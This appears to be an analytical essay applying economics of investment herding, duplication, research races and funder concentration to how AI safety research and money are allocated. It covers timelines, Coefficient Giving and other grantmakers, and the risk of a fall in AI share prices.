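A funder could also offer a larger prize for success in a neglected direction. In the example with 100 chemists, a prize about 60 percent larger for an answer found by method II would lead the selfish chemists to divide themselves between the methods as the planner would, even though the answer is worth the same whichever method finds it. Kleinberg and Oren's *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* supports this idea by showing that giving some questions more credit than they deserve can make a research community more productive.

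To set the bonus, however, the funder has to know how each method responds to extra people, which is the same information it would need to divide the chemists directly. Lemus and Bryan (2017) raise a related problem for prizes and patents. A policy that corrects the direction of research has to account for inventions that people could have made but did not, while an ordinary prize depends only on what somebody did invent. In AI safety, a judge may also be unable to recognise success, because if no disaster happens, it will be hard to tell whose work prevented it.

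Impact markets are meant to create the missing price. An investor pays for a project now, and a funder pays the investor later if the project turns out to have done good. If the funder would pay little for a fifth solution to the same problem, investors should offer less to the fifth team that proposes one, and the team would see from the low offers that the direction was crowded.

Investors who can resell their stakes early have the short horizons that Froot and colleagues describe. They will look for projects that others are about to like, and the price could rise as more investors crowd in. Payment is also unlikely after a catastrophe, so investors would have little reason to care about work that makes a catastrophe less severe without preventing it.

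Forecasting markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have a narrower use. A contract that pays a dollar if advanced AI arrives by a certain date might trade at 30 cents, which suggests a probability of about 30 percent. The best division of effort also depends on how many researchers arrive later, which a market could forecast too. A contract on how many people will be working on a given direction in 2029 would help researchers estimate the size of the crowd, which Stein's traders have to guess.

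### Funding uncorrelated approaches

In a 2026 online discussion of how to spend AI safety's rapidly growing funds, one participant argued for spreading the money across approaches that depend on different assumptions. The participant reasoned that as money goes from scarce to plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong projects to missing good ones, especially if funders reject whatever they find hard to evaluate in advance. The examples included strengthening democracy through citizens' assemblies and training AI systems to care about people instead of only following rules.

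The basic point about correlation is sound. If ten approaches each have a 10 percent chance of success and fail independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10 percent. But being different isn't enough to make an approach valuable. An eleventh independent approach with a 0.1 percent chance of success would raise the 65 percent by only about 0.03 percentage points. A funder still has to judge which unusual ideas have a reasonable chance, and the participant offers more suggestions for finding such ideas than for judging them.

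One proposal is for a large funder to divide part of its budget among regrantors, who choose grants on its behalf. They could make judgements that the funder would not have made itself. This would help much less if the funder chose regrantors who shared its assumptions, since the same view would then guide many apparently separate decisions.

The participant would also review each project after 6 to 12 months and expand those that showed unexpected value. That would be reasonable for projects whose value can be shown quickly, but for slower work it would bring back the incentive to choose topics that other people already appreciate. The argument also assumes that advanced AI will arrive soon, so funders who followed it could support dozens of very different approaches and still be making a single bet on timing.

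## Does it matter that knowledge can be shared?

When a fund buys an underpriced asset, it pushes up the price and leaves less profit for the next buyer. Research results, however, are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. If one team finds a reliable test for deception in AI systems, a hundred companies can use it, and the hundredth benefits as much as the first.

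Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information should ideally be free, because letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, but that nobody could then earn a living by producing it. Hopenhayn and Squintani count Arrow among the early writers who concluded that markets invest too little in research. They also cite an estimate that research returns about twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

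In 1990, Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on the difference between knowledge that is non-rival and knowledge that is freely available. Any number of factories can use a design at once, but its owner may be able to stop them by patenting it or keeping it secret. Some AI safety knowledge is freely available, and some is withheld. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other AI developers. Outside researchers never saw that evidence, although their using it would have left no less of it for Anthropic.

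Researchers working in the same direction can also make one another more productive. Suppose each team releases software that saves every other team 2 percent of its time. A newcomer joining 20 existing teams would then save them a combined 40 percent of one team's time, in addition to doing its own research. In a trade, a late buyer can help earlier buyers only by pushing up the price, which leaves less profit for the next buyer. So the popularity of a research direction may, up to a point, be a reason for more people to join it.

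### Two teams on one problem

Knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of a result leaves it available to everyone else. So if two teams find the same test for deception, its users are little better off than if one team had found it. The second team used up hours that it could have spent on something else.

Suppose each of two teams has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem, independently of the other. Both fail 25 percent of the time, so at least one succeeds 75 percent of the time. The second team adds 25 percentage points, half as much as the first.

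Now suppose both teams assume that deception leaves traces in a particular part of an AI model. The assumption has a 62.5 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each team has an 80 percent chance of success, and if it is wrong, both fail. Each team still has a 50 percent chance of success on its own, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 60 percent. The second team adds 10 percentage points, whereas on a different problem it might have added 50.

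Hopenhayn and Squintani use an example with two researchers and two problems to show why researchers work on the same problem too often. Each attempt is independent and has a 50 percent chance of success. A researcher who joins a rival on the more valuable problem gets, on average, half the reward if either succeeds, so the expected gain is 37.5 percent of the larger reward. Working alone on the other problem yields an expected 50 percent of the smaller reward. The researcher therefore gains by joining the rival once the larger problem is worth about 1.33 times as much as the smaller. But joining raises the chance of solving the larger problem by only 25 percentage points, while working alone raises the chance of solving the smaller one by 50, so joining does more good only if the larger problem is worth at least twice as much.

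| Two teams' attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value ratio at which doubling up pays the researcher | Value ratio at which it does the most good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 75% | 1.33 | 2 |
| Based on one doubtful assumption | 60% | 1.67 | 5 |

The shared assumption makes researchers slightly less willing to work on the same problem, but it makes doing so much less useful. If one problem is worth three times as much as the other, both researchers will choose it whether or not their attempts are independent, but this is the right choice only if they are.

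In the full model, researchers crowd into "hot" problems, which offer the highest expected reward for each researcher. These need not be the most important problems, because an easy problem of modest value can be hot too. In one rough calculation, Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the best division of researchers can be worth up to about 20 percent more than the division competition produces. They think the losses could be much larger once researchers can move to new problems after solving old ones.

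The answer also depends on how much time there is. In another of their examples, one problem is worth 3 and the other 1. A researcher working alone solves either with probability 3/8, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. With time for only one attempt, the expected value is 1.5 whether both researchers work on the more valuable problem or they split up. With time for two attempts, splitting up at first is slightly better, at 2.55 against 2.50, because they can return to the more valuable problem if the first attempt at it fails. Competing researchers still both start with the more valuable problem. The advantage of splitting up disappears if advanced AI arrives before the second attempt, so an early arrival is a modest reason to tolerate some crowding.

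The model only partly applies to AI safety, because it assumes a fixed number of researchers who pursue their own rewards. Someone who cares only about reducing risk would follow the last column of the table, provided they knew what the other researcher was doing. Many people in the field probably care about both reducing risk and their careers, so I expect them to make the same kind of mistake as Hopenhayn and Squintani's researchers, but a smaller one.

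### Duplication and replication

Repeating work is useful when the first result might be wrong. Suppose a new method for detecting deception has a 50 percent chance of working, and a team's experiment gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. After one favourable result, the method has an 80 percent chance of working. After a second favourable result from an independent experiment, the chance rises to 94 percent. But if the second team uses the same flawed data, it will repeat the first team's mistake, and the chance will stay at 80 percent.

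A good replication differs from the original wherever the original might have gone wrong. Two teams racing to be first cannot plan those differences, because neither knows what the other is doing. They may still check each other by accident, since the losing team usually finishes its work anyway. Hill and Stein found that scooped teams in structural biology were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

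Repeating a failure that someone else has not reported is harder to defend. *The Role Of Information In Innovation And Competition* models two firms that do not reveal their dead ends, because each gains when its competitor works in the wrong direction. AI safety researchers at nonprofits have little reason to want their colleagues to fail, but they may still not bother to write up a failed experiment. Knowledge from a failed experiment is as non-rival as knowledge from a successful one, but it saves other researchers no time until someone describes the experiment.

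### Races in structural biology

Competition can also lower the quality of the work that people do share. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of the structures of proteins and other large molecules. The database records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can distinguish.

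Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew before they began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive. They called this prediction the structure's potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points (60 percent) more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

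Important proteins may be harder to study, but Hill and Stein found evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain why quality fell as potential rose. They looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups had less reason to race, because only about 20 percent of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups' work than in other scientists' work.

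Later scientists recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but this was expensive. If a scientist rushes a structure in six months, the next may have to grow new crystals and spend a full year on a better version that the first could have produced in a year. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 a structure.

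Rushing is much less wasteful when other people can build on an unfinished result. Hill and Stein's example is a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If its author had published after 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any work. Some AI safety work, such as collecting cases in which AI systems misbehaved, is like this. A badly designed training experiment is more like a poor crystal, because the next team may have to run the whole experiment again.

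According to Hill and Stein, another field would show the same pattern only if its researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by finishing second, and do better work when they take more time. In a survey experiment covering several other fields, scientists who believed a project was competitive expected to work faster and, in most fields, to do fewer checks. But important projects attracted rivals much more strongly in structural biology than elsewhere. AI safety has no agreed list of problems comparable to structural biology's unsolved structures, and its researchers probably lose less by finishing second, so I expect teams to race less than in structural biology.

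Researchers may rush because they believe timelines are short, even if they have no rivals. Sometimes they will be right to, since a rough method ready in time is more useful than a careful one that comes too late. But if AI arrives later than they expected, the field may have to repeat many of the experiments.

### Attention in large fields

Although any number of people can read a paper, each person can read only a limited number of papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that this limit makes it harder for new ideas to spread in large fields. Overloaded readers rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors tie their work to those papers. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, and none keeps it long enough to spread gradually.

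Chu and Evans examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 percent when it published 100,000. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

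They also used a measure of disruption, which is high if later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. The share of papers in the top 5 percent by this measure was much lower in large fields. Multiplying each share by the number of papers in the field gives the total number of highly disruptive papers, and this comparison is less discouraging.

| Papers a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Approximate number |
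| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

By this rough calculation, a field a hundred times as large produces about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. The value of an extra paper falls sharply, but the field does not stagnate. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they accounted for time, but they could not rule out other causes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress, since a paper can solve an important problem without displacing the work it builds on.

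AI safety is probably too small for scarce attention to be its main difficulty. If each of the 600 technical staff in McAleese's count wrote two papers a year, the field would produce about 1,200 a year, close to the smallest size in the table. But many readers of safety papers also follow AI research in general, which is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. And if AI systems begin to write many safety papers, attention could become scarce even if the field hires nobody.

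### Does work for an early arrival keep its value?

A result can also be useful in more than one future. Greenblatt argues for focusing on short timelines partly because he expects work aimed at an early arrival of AI to stay fairly useful if AI comes late. He thinks work aimed at a late arrival transfers less well to an early one.

The earlier allocation example had 100 researchers now, 100 newcomers later and a 30 percent chance of an early arrival. It assigned 60 people to the early scenario, assuming that work on one scenario didn't help with the other. The table shows how that number changes if a year of work on one scenario also counts as some fraction of a year on the other.

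| Value of early-scenario work if AI comes late | Value of late-scenario work if AI comes early | Best number on the early scenario now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 60 |
| 40% | None | 100 |
| 40% | 40% | 53 |
| None | 40% | 13 |
| −20% (it does harm) | None | 50 |

If work aimed at an early arrival keeps 40 percent of its value in a late one, and work aimed at a late arrival keeps none in an early one, all 100 researchers should prepare for an early arrival. If both kinds of work keep 40 percent, fewer researchers should do so than if neither keeps any. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore holds only if short-timeline work transfers to long timelines much better than long-timeline work transfers to short ones.

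Greenblatt seems partly right. People who work on current AI systems can test their ideas, and what they learn about running good experiments should last. A theory that needs 15 more years of work may be of no use in 2028. But some short-timeline work becomes outdated quickly too. A plan that depends on how one company trains its models today, or on who currently holds a government post, could be worthless in five years. Greenblatt is offering his judgement, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the field's older work people still use.

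The last row of the table represents one reader's objection that AI companies use short timelines to justify pushing the technology forward. Another participant replied that these companies exist to build advanced AI and would do so with or without the excuse. A third answered that people still choose whether to work for or fund these companies, and that the excuse can affect those choices. I find the third point persuasive, though mainly for work that makes AI systems more capable.

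### Leaving unfinished work to AI researchers

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that slow research is worthwhile even if you are sure that AI will come soon, because AI systems could take over work that people have no time to finish. People could direct those systems towards an incomplete theory if somebody had already worked out what the theory was about. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He has in mind subjects such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

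The benefit must come mainly from leading the AI to a better question or helping people recognise a good answer, because early human work saves the AI little time. Suppose a theory needs 50 years of human effort, people have done 5 of them, and AI researchers then arrive who work 100 times as fast. They will finish in 5.4 months instead of 6. One commenter similarly concluded that people should concentrate on ways to verify an approach and on finding out whether it can work at all. Another suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

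AI systems have since taken on much more research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. So the handover that Nesov described as a future possibility has begun, at least for research on building AI.

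It is unclear whether anyone will hand over agent foundations to AI models. A commenter on Nesov's post expected AI companies to decide what their AI researchers study, so those researchers would not work on a theory that the companies' leaders did not respect. Another replied that outsiders could give the theory to publicly available models themselves. Others doubted that outsiders would have enough computing power, or that companies would keep selling access to their best models.

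Anthropic's figures partly support the first commenter. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power that the company used for AI research, and 12 percent of the portion used for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Even so, an unfashionable theory would compete for a small part of the total. Outsiders also had no access to some unreleased Anthropic models that METR's staff learned about during their review.

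AI may also be worse at this kind of research. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence of faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers. A proof in agent foundations can be right or wrong, but deciding whether the theorem is useful for understanding real AI systems takes judgement.

If AI's judgement improves enough, Nesov's argument weakens for the opposite reason, because AI will no longer need people to tell it where to start. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project is a much smaller decision than choosing which theory deserves years of work,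 but the score rose quickly. Human guidance is most valuable while AI can do the research but cannot yet tell which research is worth doing, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

Some commenters objected that an AI system capable of finishing the theory might not be trustworthy. This makes early human work more valuable if it helps people check the AI's answers, but it makes the whole plan worse if they can't. Another commenter agreed that half-finished work was better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still made it about ten times less useful. Work on theory also takes time away from testing current systems, and a wrong theory could steer the AI researchers in a bad direction. The same commenter suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before. That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

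I think Nesov shows that slow research still has some value even if timelines are short. His argument supports having a few people make neglected theories clear enough to hand over much more than it supports having a large group try to finish one of them.

### The same tools for everyone

If most researchers use the same few AI systems, they may share those systems' tendencies and mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that AI tools increased individual scientists' influence while fields narrowed to fewer topics. Each scientist therefore has good reason to use the tools, even if everyone would prefer a broader field.

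It is less clear that the narrowing does harm. The same study compared subfields and found no obvious link between the range of their topics and either their citations or how disruptive their papers were. The study concludes that variety does not harm a field and probably helps it, but the finding is equally compatible with narrowing being harmless, at least by these measures. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls AI's overall effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may make it easier to explore nearby ideas while discouraging people from exploring distant ones.

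Experiments outside science have had similar results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews studies in which ChatGPT made stories individually more creative but less varied as a set, and people who brainstormed with a language model produced more similar ideas. It notes that nobody had directly tested whether AI agents that carry out a whole research project have this effect.

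Using models from different companies may not make ideas much more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that ideas from several language models were strikingly similar, with a heavy preference for digital and technological solutions. For AI safety, that could mean many proposals for monitoring software and few for changing laws or institutions.

Tools can also influence which problems researchers choose. A contributor to an online AI safety forum worried that researchers will drift towards whatever AI agents do well, because anyone who works on something else will look slow. If the agents are best at tasks with clear answers, the field could crowd into those tasks even if no one has decided that they matter most. The contributor suggested paying people to do research that current models are bad at. This would protect some variety, though a problem that is hard for AI isn't necessarily important.

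I worry more about shared mistakes than shared topics. In the replication example, the chance that a method worked rose from 80 to 94 percent after a second favourable result, but only because the two experiments could go wrong in different ways. If both teams ask the same AI system to design the experiment, write the code and interpret the data, they may make the same error, and we will learn very little from their agreement. A replication team could guard against this by designing its experiment before it consults any AI system and by having a person check the steps where the original was most likely to fail.

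## Can a research field suffer anything like a forced sale?

In a fire sale, one holder's selling forces the next to sell, and nothing in research works quite like that. Researchers do not borrow against their projects, so no lender can make them quit after a bad month. A forced seller also leaves the other holders poorer, but when a researcher leaves, the others' results are as useful as before, and diminishing returns make each remaining researcher's next year of work more valuable.

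Many researchers could still leave at once, for example because they all lost the same donor. That would be a large loss but not a fire sale. The equivalent of a fire sale needs a feedback loop, in which one departure makes the next more likely.

### Who pays for AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that funds charitable projects, lists the field's main grantmakers and estimates how much each gives.

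| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the expected 2026 total. These shares are rough because many of the figures are guesses and some money appears twice when one grantmaker funds another. They also leave out government funding and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

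There are fewer large donors than the table suggests. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Coefficient has been adding other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

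More donors will not help much if they all take the same advice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, describes dozens of philanthropists who rely on a tiny number of advisers to find and check projects. Coefficient has a reason to stress the shortage when recruiting, but if the description is right, a few advisers could move many donors' money at once by changing their minds. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient to the only buyer in a market, though it acknowledges that AI safety has several other funders.

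### How much depends on AI shares

Much of the money the field hopes to receive next is in AI companies. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the charitable commitments of the company and its employees were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. A few days later, the shares closed at $87.64, which reduced the figure to $144 billion. If the price halved from there, the commitments would be worth $72 billion. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth another $112 billion at the initial price, but Anthropic's filing calls these pledges voluntary and revocable. All this money is for charity in general, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

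The OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to be the second-largest funder in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations, so a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI.

That is more true of the money the field expects than of the money it spends now. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, a large AI developer. He and Tuna have also moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). At that valuation, the stake would cover about three months of Coefficient's giving in 2026. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Many Anthropic employees cannot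 sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If AI shares crashed before then, organisations would mostly lose hoped-for growth rather than money for existing salaries.

Coefficient Giving is already increasing its AI safety funding, partly to build organisations that can make good use of a wave of new donations, although it says it is unclear how much will arrive or when. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training as $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026.

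Research usually comes closest to financial leverage when an organisation hires staff before their future salaries are secure, because it takes on fixed costs against uncertain income. A group with costs of $5 million a year and $5 million in reserve can survive for a year without a new grant, but only for six months if it doubles its staff. Longer grants help, as investors' three-year commitments helped LTCM. Coefficient staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

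### What happened when a large funder collapsed

The field was tested in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its Future Fund, which had quickly become a major funder of AI safety. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, lost about half of its available assets that same year, largely because Meta's share price fell. Coefficient paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas until early 2023 but kept paying existing grants.

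One funder's exit can harm projects that never took its money. Suppose there are 100 equally expensive projects, of which funder A supports 60 and funder B supports 40. If A collapses, all 100 apply to B, which still has enough money for 40. If the two groups are equally good and B picks the best 40 overall, it will choose about 24 of A's projects and 16 of its own. So about 24 of B's original projects lose their grants, even though B has as much money as before.

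But 60 projects still close, as many as A used to support. A's collapse changes which projects close without adding to the total. In the earlier example of two funds that owned the same bond, A's forced sales did add to the total, because they made B poorer and B then had to sell too.

But Berger also gives a reason to spend more on reducing catastrophic risks. The collapse of the Future Fund more than halved the money that Open Philanthropy expected others to spend in those areas. If returns are logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy assumes by default, each extra dollar there then does more than twice as much good. Low prices also attract buyers in a fire sale, but unlike Open Philanthropy, holders facing margin calls have lenders to satisfy and so cannot buy.

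Some Future Fund grantees had planned around promised money that never came or that they later had to return. A demand to return a grant is probably the nearest thing to a margin call that AI safety researchers have faced. But these demands resulted from fraud at the donor's company, not from any fall in the value of the research.

Smaller funders have left since then without causing others to leave. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Another foundation planned to give $20 million a year to AI safety but seems not to have done so. Total giving rose anyway, according to Manifund's figures. Exits during a boom are a weak test of whether one funder's exit leads to others, since the remaining funders had plenty of money to replace what was lost.

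### Can one missed date discredit everyone?

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns that if people name a year for transformative AI and it passes without incident, others may write off their whole community. He expects some of this in 2027. Many media outlets reported *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, as a firm prediction, although it was meant to illustrate what might happen.

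How much trust forecasters lose when advanced AI fails to arrive by a predicted date depends on what the audience thought the forecast was. Suppose a policymaker thinks a group of forecasters is 70 percent likely to be reliable and 30 percent likely to be alarmist. She gives advanced AI a 2 percent chance of arriving by the date if the group is alarmist, and takes the group's forecast as the true probability if it is reliable.

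| What she heard | Her trust before the date | Her trust if the date passes quietly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "There is a 30% chance by then" | 70% | 62% |
| "It is almost certain by then" (95%) | 70% | 11% |

Forecasters usually say something closer to the first statement. Ord reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by that year. If a newspaper reports this as "2028" and the AI doesn't arrive by then, the forecast will look wrong, even though Kokotajlo thought that outcome likely.

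The damage can spread to researchers who never named a date. If the policymaker stops listening to everyone who warns about AI, they will also ignore a careful policy paper from another group. Some of that group's researchers may then move to other work, leaving fewer trusted people to defend the field. This is the most plausible feedback loop of the three. Crowding around one date makes it worse, because a single quiet year could not discredit everyone if researchers had published different dates and wide ranges.

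The aftermath of FTX's collapse suggests that the loop is weak, at least for funding. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was prominent in effective altruism, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the movement's name now has "a lot of baggage". Yet Coefficient's commitments to AI safety have grown about sixfold since 2024. Its main donors already believed in the cause, though, and AI was advancing quickly enough to make the warnings more convincing. Coefficient now says that people who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct. A few years of slow AI progress would remove that source of support just when the field needed it.

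A predicted date could even be missed because people heeded the warning. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If its warnings helped persuade companies to do so, the forecast might look wrong to anyone who had forgotten that condition.

A loss of trust in researchers' forecasts would hurt technical work less than policy work. A test for deception would still work, although AI companies might be slower to adopt it.

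### When organisations close together

Research organisations take years to build. In 2019, Coefficient made its first grant to the training programme that became MATS, which was then a side project for some Stanford students. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. If a funder closed it in a bad year, sending the same amount of money two years later would not restore it.

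Organisations also rely on one another for software, training and advice. Suppose each of 21 organisations makes every other one 2 percent more productive, so that each produces 1.4 times what it would alone. If 10 close, each of the remaining 11 produces 1.2 times what it would alone. The field has then lost 48 percent of its organisations but 55 percent of its output. This amplification is real but small, and published papers and software remain usable after their authors have gone.

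People who expect an organisation to close may also leave early and make closure more likely. In an online discussion of three-month research grants, one grantmaker expected that many recipients would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and that project leaders would struggle to hire anyone. Similarly, the fear among LTCM's banks that it would fail pushed it closer to failure. But a struggling organisation can lose staff this way whether or not its field is crowded.

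Researchers who lose one job can take another, which limits the damage. Coefficient says there are currently more promising projects than people to work on them. After a general fall in donations, more of the openings would probably be at AI companies, where safety researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. Those who moved there could continue some of their research, but they might be hard to persuade to return to a nonprofit, and they would no longer be independent of the companies they studied.

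### Would a crash have advantages?

A fall in AI shares might mean that AI is progressing more slowly than investors expected, which would give researchers more time. In a 2024 forum post, one writer guessed that a 50 percent fall could push back their forecast for advanced AI by a couple of years. Suppose a field spends $1 billion a year and would have had five years before advanced AI arrived. If a crash halved its budget, its total spending over those five years would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Two extra years at the lower budget would raise the total to $3.5 billion, making up for less than half of the loss.

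Shares can also fall for reasons that have little to do with progress, such as higher interest rates. Anthropic's share price fell by about 10 percent from the close of its first day of trading to the close of its third, but that drop didn't mean AI had become less dangerous. If AI companies responded to a crash by spending less on safety, the need for outside scrutiny could increase while the budget for it shrank, a concern raised in TNW.

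Donors can protect themselves by selling some of their AI shares and buying other assets, as Moskovitz has gradually done with Meta. Anthropic's founders will have to wait to sell some of their shares, possibly until November 2027. Coefficient Giving donates any shares it receives from its own investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a conflict of interest, but this doesn't protect its budget.

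Some donors deliberately hold AI shares so that they will have more money if AI advances quickly. This makes sense only if they can spend the money in time. MacAskill and Taylor point out that funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. This is a reason to sell some shares early, even for a donor who expects AI to advance quickly.

Another forum author argues that a crash would be an unusually good time to restrict AI. Companies would have less money and political influence, and their opponents, including artists, environmentalists and whistleblowers, could unite behind measures such as limits on computing power. The author admits that rules aimed specifically at human-level AI would be harder to pass, because the public would doubt that such AI was possible. The same crash could weaken AI companies and discredit the people who had warned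 about them. The field could use the opportunity only if its organisations survived the crash, which is a reason to keep money in reserve beforehand.

### What can recover

In August 2007, quant funds that kept their positions recovered most of their losses in a day. Donors' fortunes can also recover, though more slowly. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had regained about half of what it lost in 2022.

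Research that nobody did in the meantime is harder to recover. Suppose a field would have done 1,000 researcher-years of work before advanced AI arrived, and a funding crash removes 150 of them. If each tenfold increase in work adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, as assumed earlier, the crash lowers that chance by about 1.4 points. Funders can later pay for extra researchers to bring the total back to 1,000, but only if AI arrives later than expected.

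If the work has to happen in sequence, a research field cannot fully recover through late arrivals. The people who left also took some of their knowledge with them, whereas a share is the same asset before and after a crash.

### Why spread research across directions?

Most investors would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $2 million or nothing, because the second million would matter less to them. They diversify partly to make their returns less volatile. A funder trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe has no such reason to prefer a guaranteed cut of one percentage point to an even chance of a two-point cut or none.

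A funder should still spread its money across research directions if returns diminish. Suppose the first $50 million spent on one direction cuts the risk by an average of 1.5 points, and the second $50 million by only 0.5. The first $50 million spent on a different direction cuts it by an average of 0.75. Splitting $100 million between them cuts the risk by an average of 2.25 points, compared with 2 for putting it all into the better direction. The split achieves more on average even if the second direction's results are much less certain. Coefficient Giving applies this logic by trying to make an extra dollar do about the same amount of good in each of its funds.

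The other reason is that projects based on the same assumption can fail together. Whether this matters depends on how the projects combine. The table shows two projects that each have a 50 percent chance of success.

| What the field needs | If the projects are independent | If they succeed or fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one success | 75% | 50% |
| Both to succeed | 25% | 50% |

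Two investments that move independently always give a steadier return than two equally volatile ones that move together. Independent research projects are better only when one's success can make up for another's failure, as may be the case with two methods of detecting deception. But a safety test and a law requiring companies to use it depend on each other, so it makes little sense to prepare the test for 2028 and the law for 2040. A shared view of timelines can therefore help people whose work has to fit together, while making the field as a whole more vulnerable if that view is wrong. Coefficient tries to allow for both, with one team that plans specifically for short timelines and others that hedge across several.

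A funder has good reason to want a steady income. If the returns to its spending are logarithmic, spending $1 billion in each of two years achieves more than spending $500 million in one and $1.5 billion in the other. The funder can therefore invest cautiously and still make very risky grants.

### Which losses does the crowd make worse?

If AI arrives late, plans that were useful only for an early arrival lose their value. The loss is larger if many people worked on them, but one person's failure doesn't cause another's. The same is true if a major donor's wealth collapses and all its grantees lose their funding. When those grantees compete for the remaining grants, some projects backed by other funders close instead, but the competition doesn't by itself increase the total number of closures.

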